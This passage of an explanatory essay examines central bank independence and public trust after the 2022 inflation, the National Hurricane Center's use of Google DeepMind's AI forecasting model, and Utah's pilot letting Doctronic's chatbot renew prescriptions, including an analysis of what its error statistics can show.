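The main argument for taking interest rate decisions away from politicians is that they cannot keep a promise about inflation. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation and unions accept 2% wage rises. Before an election, the government cuts rates to create jobs, and prices rise by 5%. The next year, the unions do not believe the promise and demand 5%. Once wages have caught up, the country has higher inflation and no more jobs than before. Officials who do not face elections have less reason to break the promise, even if they are no cleverer than ministers.

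Supporters could also point to a 1993 study by the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which compared rich countries over several decades and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without visibly slower growth. Another economist, Adam Posen, objected that independence might not be the cause, since powerful groups that strongly oppose inflation, especially banks, may secure both low inflation and an independent central bank. But low inflation in the 1990s and 2000s made the case for independence easy to accept, whichever explanation was right.

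Independence also has limits. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, a committee of nine people sets British interest rates by majority vote, but the government sets the target, which has been 2% inflation since 2003. The growers could make a similar bargain with the frost forecaster by choosing the temperature their orchards must stay above and letting her decide when to light the heaters. The ECB has more freedom. The EU treaties make price stability its main objective and forbid it to take instructions from governments, and the ECB itself decided that price stability means 2% inflation.

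Even a narrow power like this creates winners and losers. A saver wants the committee to raise interest rates, while a family with a large mortgage wants it to cut them. In a Bank of England (2026) survey published in June, 34% of respondents said lower rates would be best for them personally and 23% said higher rates would.

### What the inflation did to trust

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than five times the Bank of England's target. Every quarter the Bank pays a polling company to ask people how satisfied they are with the way it sets interest rates to control inflation. It reports the result as the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied.

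| Survey | Net satisfaction with the Bank of England |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | +25 |
| August 2021 | +18 |
| August 2023 | −21 |
| May 2024 | −4 |
| August 2024 | +4 |
| February 2025 | +1 |
| May 2025 | +6 |
| August 2025 | +2 |
| November 2025 | −1 |
| February 2026 | +2 |
| May 2026 | −2 |

The 2021 figures come from the Bank of England (2021). FXStreet's *BoE Survey* (2023) reported −21 as a record low. The 2024 figures come from Mehta's *BoE Survey* (2024), and the 2025 figures from the Bank of England (2025) and AJ Bell's *Consumers expect UK inflation rate to slow in 2026*. The two most recent figures come from the Bank's June release.

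Satisfaction recovered only partly when inflation fell. It dropped 46 points between February 2021 and August 2023. Inflation returned to 2% in May 2024, and by August satisfaction had regained 25 of those points. It then stopped improving, and in May 2026 it was 27 points below its February 2021 level.

Ipsos took over the survey from Kantar in February 2022, and differences between the firms could explain a few points of the fall, but hardly all 46. Savanta ran the August 2026 survey, so later figures may not be strictly comparable either.

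The recovery may be incomplete partly because people notice prices more than the inflation rate. When inflation falls from 11% to 2%, the weekly shop still costs more than it did the year before. By the middle of 2025, British consumer prices were more than a quarter higher than at the start of 2021. Respondents to the May 2026 survey put current inflation at 5%, while the official figure for August of that year was 3.1%.

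Another reason is that the Bank kept missing its target. Inflation rose again in 2025, to 3.8% in the summer. In its February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* the Bank was increasingly confident that inflation would soon be close to 2%. Conflict in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and the committee warned in its September statement, reproduced in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Erklärung der Bank of England zur Ratssitzung* (2026), that inflation would probably rise further. The survey cannot show whether people still resent what happened in 2022 or are irritated that inflation is still a problem, and only a few years of inflation near 2% could make that clear.

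People also want both low inflation and low interest rates from the Bank, which are hard to combine. In May 2026, 78% said faster price rises would weaken the economy and 4% said they would strengthen it. But 38% thought lower interest rates would be best for the economy, and only 12% wanted higher ones. Some of the dissatisfaction is therefore with the higher interest rates the Bank uses to control inflation.

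### The ECB and the euro

In the European Commission's regular Eurobarometer survey, trust in the ECB fell after the 2008 financial crisis, and for several years in the following decade more people in the euro area distrusted it than trusted it. Governments gave it more responsibility despite its unpopularity, and in 2014 it took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks.

Euro-area inflation reached 10.6% in October 2022. FXStreet's *Citizens’ trust in the ECB still in tatters* (2024) reported that Commerzbank's economists still saw a crisis of trust in early 2024, when inflation was already below 3%. They based this on households' doubts that inflation would return to 2%, which don't directly measure trust in the ECB.

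The Eurobarometer results that the Commission publicises most, on the euro and the EU, are very good. The European Commission (2025) reported that support for the euro had reached 83% in the euro area, the highest ever, and that 52% of Europeans trusted the EU, the most since 2007. Dreher, Jütting and Schölermann (2025), who are ECB staff, also wrote about the record support for the euro in *Hitting record highs*. Support was almost unchanged in spring 2026, at 82%.

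This looks like diffuse support, since people stayed attached to the currency while it was losing value quickly. Unlike the British series, though, these figures are weak evidence of whether the ECB has regained the trust it lost. Someone can be glad not to change money at the border and still think that the ECB raised rates a year too late.

### The powers stayed where they were

Neither bank lost its power over interest rates. In September 2026 the Bank of England's committee voted six to three to keep its rate at 3.75%. It did not need a minister's approval, and it was still aiming for 2% inflation.

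When inflation is more than one percentage point away from Britain's 2% target, the formal penalty is that the governor of the Bank of England has to write to the chancellor, the finance minister, to explain why and what the Bank will do about it. The Bank's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) is a recent example from September. The exchange covers the first two steps in Schmidt and Wood's account of accountability, giving information and discussing it. The third step, punishment, is mostly missing, because the government can choose someone else when a committee member's term ends but cannot dismiss a member for a bad forecast.

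The failure did lead the Bank to ask Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he recommended that it overhaul its outdated software and how it presents uncertainty. A House of Lords committee also called for closer parliamentary scrutiny.

While campaigning to become prime minister in 2022, Liz Truss promised to review the Bank of England's mandate. In office she announced large tax cuts without saying how she would pay for them, and investors sold British government bonds so fast that the Bank had to buy some. She announced her resignation after little more than six weeks, without having changed the mandate.

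### Does procedure protect experts who fail?

Italy's parliament removed two expert governments within days of changing its mind, while the central banks kept their powers through the worst inflation in four decades. The difference lies in the rules for removal, since Monti and Draghi also came to office lawfully, with some of the largest confidence votes in the history of the republic. An Italian government falls when enough members of parliament withdraw their confidence. A government that wanted to end the Bank of England's independence would have to pass an act of Parliament, in public, with lenders watching. Changing the ECB's mandate would require every EU member state to agree to a new treaty and ratify it.

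A British government with a majority could end the Bank of England's control of interest rates by amending the 1998 act. The act already allows the Treasury to give the Bank instructions on rates in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval, but no government has ever done so. The Bank's independence may depend partly on politicians not wanting to end it, either because they expect investors to punish them or because they are glad that somebody else takes the blame for expensive mortgages.

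The contrast has other possible explanations. Monti decided on pensions, taxes and employment law all at once, while a central bank has essentially one unpopular tool. The central banks could also blame much of the inflation on the war in Ukraine, and governments may have accepted that excuse. The fall to −21 suggests that the British public did not fully accept it, and public anger alone would probably have endangered a body that depended on approval.

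Legal protection also gives slow policies time to work. Raising interest rates hurts borrowers at once but lowers inflation only a year or two later. If a parliament could have dismissed the Bank's committee by a simple vote in August 2023, it might have done so just as the policy was beginning to succeed. Monti's pension reform also had immediate drawbacks and distant benefits, and he was in office for only 13 months. Anyone judged only on current results has good reason to avoid such policies.

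A loss of public trust can do harm even when central bankers are protected from dismissal. Commercial banks follow the official rate whatever their customers think of the people who set it, but workers and firms also act on the inflation they expect. If they doubt that the central bank will meet its 2% target, they push for higher wages and prices, and the bank has to keep rates high for longer. bbc.bm reported in 2025 that British rate-setters disagree about surveys of expected inflation, with some seeing little more than a reaction to the latest price figures and others a possible loss of faith in the Bank of England.

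Legal guarantees do not always protect a central bank's independence. Turkey guaranteed its central bank's independence by law in 2001, but in 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gave himself the power to appoint and dismiss the governor by decree. He removed three governors between 2019 and 2021. The last, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising interest rates to fight inflation. Inflation passed 80% the following year.

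## Hurricane forecasting: an AI model that earned a place in official forecasts

A hurricane forecast can be checked within five days, while voters may wait years to find out whether a finance minister or a central bank was right. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and after each season it publishes its forecast errors alongside those of the computer models its staff consulted. In 2025 the Center began consulting AI models. One of them, from Google DeepMind, outperformed almost every other forecast that year, including, on several measures, the Center's own.

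### How the Center makes a forecast

While a storm is active, a specialist at the Center issues a forecast every six hours. It gives the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight points from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

The specialist has about three hours to prepare a forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that starts from conditions at 12:00 Universal Time and goes out at 15:00. The main American physics model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00, so the specialist uses the 06:00 run after a program has shifted it to match the storm's actual position at 12:00. If the 06:00 run put the storm 20 miles too far north at 12:00, the program moves the predicted track south. The Center marks these shifted versions with the letter I, so the GFS becomes GFSI and DeepMind's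 model becomes GDMI.

Physics models such as the GFS solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which takes a supercomputer several hours. DeepMind's model has learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and it produces a forecast in minutes. Because it is fast, Google can run it many times per forecast from slightly different starting conditions, up to 50 times in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026. GDMI is the average of these runs.

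Specialists have long relied most on consensus aids, which combine the output of several models. The simplest kind takes an average. If three models put a storm 30 miles west, 10 miles west and 50 miles east of Tampa, the average is about three miles east of the city, and the errors partly cancel. A corrected consensus such as the Center's HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well and adjusts for their biases. If a model has kept placing storms too far west, HCCA moves its forecast east before combining it with the others.

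### How the Center scores it

After each storm, the Center's staff review all the data and settle on a "best track", a smoothed record of the storm's position and strength every six hours. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same moment. The intensity error is the size of the difference between the forecast and actual wind speeds.

Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the Center also calculates skill, which compares the error with that of a deliberately simple model called CLIPER5. This baseline knows how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving, but nothing about the current weather around it. The formula is

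skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025 the official two-day forecasts for Atlantic storms had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.15 miles), compared with 190.6 for CLIPER5, which gives the official forecasts a skill of 72%. When the Center compares models, it uses only forecasts that all of them made, so a model's average can't look better because it has no forecasts for the hard storms.

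Google owns the model and the Center scores its forecasts, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the Center is not a complete outsider. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* quotes the Center's director, Michael Brennan, as saying that the Center worked with Google to train the model on the Center's own best-track data. The Center also scores its own forecasts in the same tables, so pride gives it a reason to favor them over the model's. It does publish unwelcome results. US law sets it annual accuracy goals, and it reported missing both of the 2025 goals for two-day Atlantic forecasts, one for track and one for intensity.

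### The model's first season

Cangialosi and colleagues give these average track errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles:

| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind (GDMI) | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
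| Simple consensus (TVCA) | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| GFS (GFSI) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |

From one to three days ahead, DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's. Cangialosi and colleagues call this lead slight, which seems too modest, since the Center's own three-day forecasts that year were only 5% better than its average for the previous five years. At four days, DeepMind and the official forecast were practically level. At five days, the official forecast was a little better than DeepMind, and HCCA was better than both. The GFS's errors were about twice as large as DeepMind's at every lead time from two days onward.

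The average intensity errors, in knots (nautical miles per hour), were much closer:

| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind (GDMI) | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Simple consensus (IVCN) | 9.6 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
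| GFS (GFSI) | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |

The DeepMind model's tie on intensity surprised meteorologists more than its lead in forecasting storm tracks did. They had long assumed that forecasting intensity requires a very detailed simulation of the storm's core, which the model does not have.

Results were more mixed in the eastern Pacific. The Center's track forecasts set accuracy records there, yet DeepMind's four-day track error was still 27% smaller, at 56.7 nautical miles against 77.8. The official intensity forecasts were more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time, with an error of 10.5 knots against 12.9 at three days.

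These samples are smaller than they look. The three-day Atlantic figures cover 103 forecasts, but these come from at most eleven storms, because the model was not yet available for the season's first two. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so a few long-lived hurricanes could have decided the ranking.

### Why the Weather Service still puts the official forecast first

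In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett advised the public to focus on the official forecast. He said verification over many storms showed it to be "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast". The National Hurricane Center's Atlantic track figures for 2025 contradict this at every lead time up to four days.

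The statement holds over a longer period. In the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts were about as good as the best consensus aids and beat every individual model in the comparison, including the European one, which came closest. DeepMind's model was not included because it had run for only part of one season. Hogsett also mentioned consistency, meaning how little a forecast for a given day changes from one update to the next. The Center's forecasts were steadier than those of the GFS, the European and British models and HCCA, but DeepMind's model was not in that comparison either. Hogsett's advice was accurate for most of the models the public has heard of, but it did not cover DeepMind's, the newest and best one.

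Specialists could also see DeepMind's output before they issued the official forecast, so the tables compare the model with forecasters who knew its prediction and sometimes departed from it. In 2025, those departures made Atlantic track forecasts worse on average.

Some of those departures may have been deliberate. As the meteorologist Michael Lowry explains in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A track that shifts 60 miles west in the morning and back by midday makes it harder for an emergency manager to decide on a large evacuation. A model with a lower average error can therefore be less useful to that manager.

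### From experiment to consensus aid

When Google and the National Hurricane Center began their partnership in June 2025, the evidence for the model's accuracy came from Google. WJXT's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025) reported Google's claim that, in tests on the 2023 and 2024 seasons, the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 87 miles closer to the storm's actual position than the European model's. Nobody had peer-reviewed the model, and the Center was not yet using it for official forecasts. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, described the partnership as a way for the Center to evaluate new models quickly and give Google feedback.

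Specialists began using AI models as guidance later that month, according to Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). At this stage they could consult the model or ignore it. Its first prominent test was Hurricane Erin in August. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports the finding of James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who scores the models independently, that DeepMind had the best track and intensity forecasts for Erin over the first three days. It even beat the corrected consensus aids. At the end of the season Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that it was "the best guidance we saw this year".

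In 2026, Brown says, the Center added the model to some of its track and intensity consensus aids, so it influences them whether or not the specialist has looked at its forecast. If four models agree on a landfall point and DeepMind's is 50 miles east of them, a simple average of the five moves 10 miles east. A corrected consensus automatically gives more weight to a model that performs well and less to one that starts to fail.

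That August, *Nature* published a study of the model by DeepMind researchers and Center forecasters. WGCU's *Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise* (2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier two-day ones. An extra day helps a county that has to evacuate its hospitals. Because the model's developers helped write the study, it is less independent evidence than the Center's verification report.

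### Melissa: forecasting a Category 5 from an 80 mph storm

In October 2025, a storm called Melissa was moving slowly through the Caribbean. WUSF (2025) reported that a week before landfall, the GFS model predicted Melissa would turn too early to hit Jamaica. DeepMind's model predicted it would reach Jamaica and strengthen to Category 5, the top of the scale, with winds of at least 157 mph.

Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane with 80 mph winds when the Center forecast that it would become a Category 5. The Center had never made such a forecast for a hurricane that weak. It had usually raised the expected peak step by step as a storm grew, so its forecasts often lagged behind the storm's actual strengthening. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 185 mph and killed dozens of people.

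Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that the forecasters named DeepMind's model as a reason for their confidence, both at the time and in their analysis after the season. It was not the only reason. Brennan told KSL that some physics models also support early forecasts of rapid strengthening, and that the Center had made similarly bold forecasts for Helene and Milton. Both storms came in 2024, before the Center had DeepMind's model. Without the model, the Center might have made the same forecast for Melissa, perhaps a day later.

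Google has used the episode in its publicity, for instance in Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026). But Hogsett told Freedman that results across a whole season matter more than one storm, and a DeepMind representative also warned against reading too much into Melissa.

### Isaias: following the model from the first advisory

The Center went further a year later. In its first advisory on the storm that became Isaias, on 6 October 2026, it forecast a Category 2 hurricane and a track close to DeepMind's. Many physics models predicted a weaker storm that would come ashore farther west, near Louisiana or Mississippi.

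Brennan explained to KSL that the AI models had changed less from one run to the next, the physics models had been inconsistent, and the AI guidance had "proven to be pretty reliable". The Center deferred to the AI model based on its track record and did not claim to know what it had picked up in the atmosphere that the others had missed.

The specialists still did not copy DeepMind's track. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reported that on 7 October the Center moved its own track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane, after peaking at Category 3. The storm killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

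*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that DeepMind's model predicted the landfall point most accurately of the models compared and, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based European and American models predicted landfall at least a day too late. The Center's track forecast would probably have been slightly better if it had followed DeepMind's model throughout. These comparisons came from HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded in June 2026 after leading the introduction of AI models at the Center, so he has a stake in the result. The specialists forecast intensity better than the model, by 20 to 40% according to Brennan.

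### What the misses cost it

Infobae also reported Brennan's remark that the model poorly forecast the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that in 2025 DeepMind's model was the best at predicting rapid strengthening two to three days ahead but struggled to predict it a day or so ahead, when people have the least time to react.

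Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, showed a different problem. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track errors for that storm, but its forecasts jumped around while the Center shifted its own steadily east. Franklin thought the Center had settled on the correct track sooner. A forecast can have a small average error and still be wrong when island officials have to decide whether to close schools.

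Despite this, the model has kept its place. The Center sent its observations to Google, which uses them to correct the model, and Brown still counts it among the best-performing aids. Forecasters seem to be more forgiving than many participants in experiments, who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Forecasters can weigh one bad storm against a whole season of scores, and blending models reduces the effect of any single miss. In 2025 the GFS had its worst Atlantic season in more than two decades, largely because of Melissa, but the Center still consults it.

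The model has not yet made an error as serious as the GFS's on Melissa when a storm threatened a crowded coast and the Center was following the model's forecast. Until it does, its good standing among forecasters is evidence only of how they treat small errors.

The model has done well again so far in 2026. In Franklin's scores up to 6 September, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity it was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was better than both. In mid-October, Lowry reported that DeepMind was still ahead on track across all storms. A second good season, with different storms, makes it much less likely that the 2025 result was luck.

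But few of those storms were in the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counted ten named storms there and only one hurricane, Isaias. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026). Franklin's figures are also preliminary. The Center published its 2025 verification report in late March 2026, so it will probably publish its own scores for 2026 in the spring of 2027.

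### Being right without an explanation

Specialists can examine why a physics model made a forecast. If the GFS shows a storm turning north because it predicts that a ridge of high pressure will weaken, they can check the ridge against balloon and satellite readings and discount the forecast if the ridge is holding. DeepMind's model gives them a track without a ridge to check. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", Lowry says of AI models in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), and he says the same of their mistakes. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".

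Franklin told Freedman he worries that the model is not tied to physics and can produce any answer that past data seem to support. This would matter most for a storm unlike those in its training data. The model's accurate forecast of Melissa, one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, weakens this concern somewhat. Specialists can also check how much the model's many runs differ, which shows how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in the starting conditions, but all the runs could share the same mistake.

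The model also depends on the physics models that it beats. Google trained it partly on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, which the European weather centre made by combining old observations with a physics model. Each new forecast starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere that the centre's physics system produces. If governments stopped paying for physics models because AI had overtaken them, they would also cut off the AI model's data.

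One system's good record does not show that others of the same type are equally good. The European centre's AI model also forecast storm tracks very well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were no better than the simple baseline. The reconstructed weather data is coarse and makes hurricanes look weaker than they were. Google had corrected for this by adding the recorded wind speeds of past storms.

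Part of DeepMind's record comes from earlier versions of its model. Google updated the model's storm tracker in September 2025, in the middle of the season that the Center scored, and was using a newer version, WeatherNext 3, by the time of Isaias. HurriLab found that all the current versions performed about equally well on that storm, which is reassuring. But Google can change the model within weeks, and forecasters would need a number of storms to notice if an update made it worse.

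### What the Center kept

The Center still issues the forecasts, watches and warnings. It issues a watch about 48 hours before dangerous winds or a storm surge are likely to arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. Hogsett answers with a "resounding" no when asked in the National Weather Service interview whether AI will replace human forecasters. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but he and his colleagues also give practical reasons. Brown told The Straits Times that an algorithm does not analyze live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. The official 12-hour forecasts of Atlantic intensity are consistent with this, with an average error of 6.1 knots against 7.1 for DeepMind's. Brennan adds that people need to know about hazards such as flooding, which a line on a map does not show.

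The specialists consult the model on every storm and defer to it on some. They do so for one kind of question, on which its forecasts have been scored. Unlike the fruit growers in the frost forecaster example who stopped buying thermometers, they have kept their other models, their aircraft and their scoring.

The public has not had to accept the model. Residents of Destin who boarded up their windows were responding to familiar warnings from the Center, and many had probably never heard of DeepMind. State and local officials, who order evacuations, also act on the Center's forecast. When the season ended, NOAA's administrator credited its "unparalleled forecasting skill and scientific expertise".

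The Center can also drop the model from its consensus aids without changing a law or asking voters, and it has AI models from the European centre and the National Weather Service to fall back on. Google, which owns the model, could withdraw it too.

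## Utah: an AI system allowed to renew prescriptions

Utah has agreed to let an AI system make decisions that take effect without a human's approval, whereas Google's hurricane model only advises the specialists who issue the forecasts. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company founded in 2023, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Seven months later, doctors were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

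### A promise not to enforce the rules

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

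Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, as long as the company kept to the agreement. The state did not license the chatbot itself. The promise also covers doctors who have no direct dealings with the patient but whose names appear on renewals that the AI decided. Patients keep the right to sue. The waiver lasts 12 months, and either side may end it at any time for any reason.

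Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that letting an AI system renew prescriptions amounts to giving "something that is not human a medical license". The system's permission is much less protected than a doctor's licence, which a state normally can't take away without proving misconduct or incompetence.

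Utah cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, but it has not authorised any AI chatbots and has indicated it will take a hands-off approach. Doctronic considers its system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The company's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

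### What the system may renew

A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about side effects, new symptoms, allergies and other medicines. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

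The chatbot may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and the company also left out injectables. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that pain management drugs were also excluded, but the pain relievers ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list. The list also includes several blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

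### Authority in three stages

The agreement gives the system more freedom as doctors check more of its decisions:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press reports differ from the agreement on two points. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes it the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be a much weaker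 check than reviewing all of them.

The agreement also sets no numerical threshold that the system must meet before it moves to the next phase. It specifies what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, and the state decides whether the results are good enough.

### What the evidence measured

Doctronic's record helped it get the agreement. Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the company came with "statistics on how good their product had been" and was looking for the next step. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and no independent reviewers had checked it.

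A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). But that figure came from a study of urgent care, where patients want to know what is wrong with them today, while a doctor renewing a blood pressure drug needs to notice what has changed since the last visit.

Matching treatment plans also seems to have been an easy test. The diagnoses differed in about 95 of the 500 cases, but the plans differed in only four. Different minor illnesses often call for the same treatment, so the AI could get the illness wrong and still agree with the doctor on treatment.

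Even if the AI and doctors agreed on every renewal, that would not show that patients did well. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew a blood pressure drug, and 20 of them have developed kidney trouble that makes it unsafe. The AI and the reviewing doctor see the same information, which includes no recent blood tests, and both approve all 1,000 requests. They agree in 100% of cases, but 20 people go on taking a drug that could harm them. A second AI system that required a recent blood test and refused those 20 would protect them, but it would agree with the doctor in only 98% of cases.

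The American College of Physicians similarly argued in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The National Hurricane Center can check its model's forecasts against a storm's actual path. The equivalent for Doctronic would be to compare how patients fared in the months after it renewed their prescriptions with how similar patients fared after doctors renewed theirs.

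### The first five months

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that neither the company nor the public had told the Office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

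Fierce Healthcare reported the results of the first five months, which the state published in May. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 698 |
| AI did not approve and passed to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor called this overcautious | 87 |

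The figure of 1,000 is only illustrative. Fierce Healthcare described the real sample as small but did not give its size. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the Office has since begun an independent review.

Doctronic reports that doctors agreed with 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, but it counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. The second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor might have doubted some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. The first doctor's 91% agreement rate is fairer, though it also measures whether a renewal looked right given the information the AI had collected.

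The 87 overcautious referrals caused delay but probably little danger. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. This would make the system more useful, but the additional approvals would come from cases it had referred as doubtful, where a serious mistake is most likely. The earlier results would therefore be weaker evidence about the adjusted system.

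### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose that doctors review the first 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If serious errors occur at a rate *p*, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing such a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

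This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 250 cases, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in one of every 83 renewals would have about a 5% chance of completing the first phase without one.

| Cases without a serious error | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
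| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a serious error rate of 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 patients are too few to show that. If doctors also reviewed the renewals of all 1,000 patients in phase two and still found no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate would fall to 0.24%, or 48 errors in 20,000 renewals.

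The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for individual medicines. If 2% of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, that would be five people. Finding no errors in those five cases would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut 3/*n* is too crude for such small numbers.) A review of 250 patients in each class of medicine, which is what Politico reported, would be much stronger evidence about blood thinners.

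The calculation also assumes that a doctor notices every serious error, which is unlikely if the chatbot never asked the right question. And it assumes that later patients resemble the first ones, who may be healthier or more comfortable with technology.

Phase three could easily miss rare errors. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten serious errors, doctors who checked a random 5% would have only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Complaints and pharmacists would reveal some of the rest.

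Whether an error rate of 1.2% is unacceptable depends on how often doctors make the same mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that national data on how closely they review them are limited. The AI may turn out to be safer than this practice. But no number of error-free cases could support Oskowitz's claim, reported in Becker's Hospital Review, that it is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

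### The doctors object

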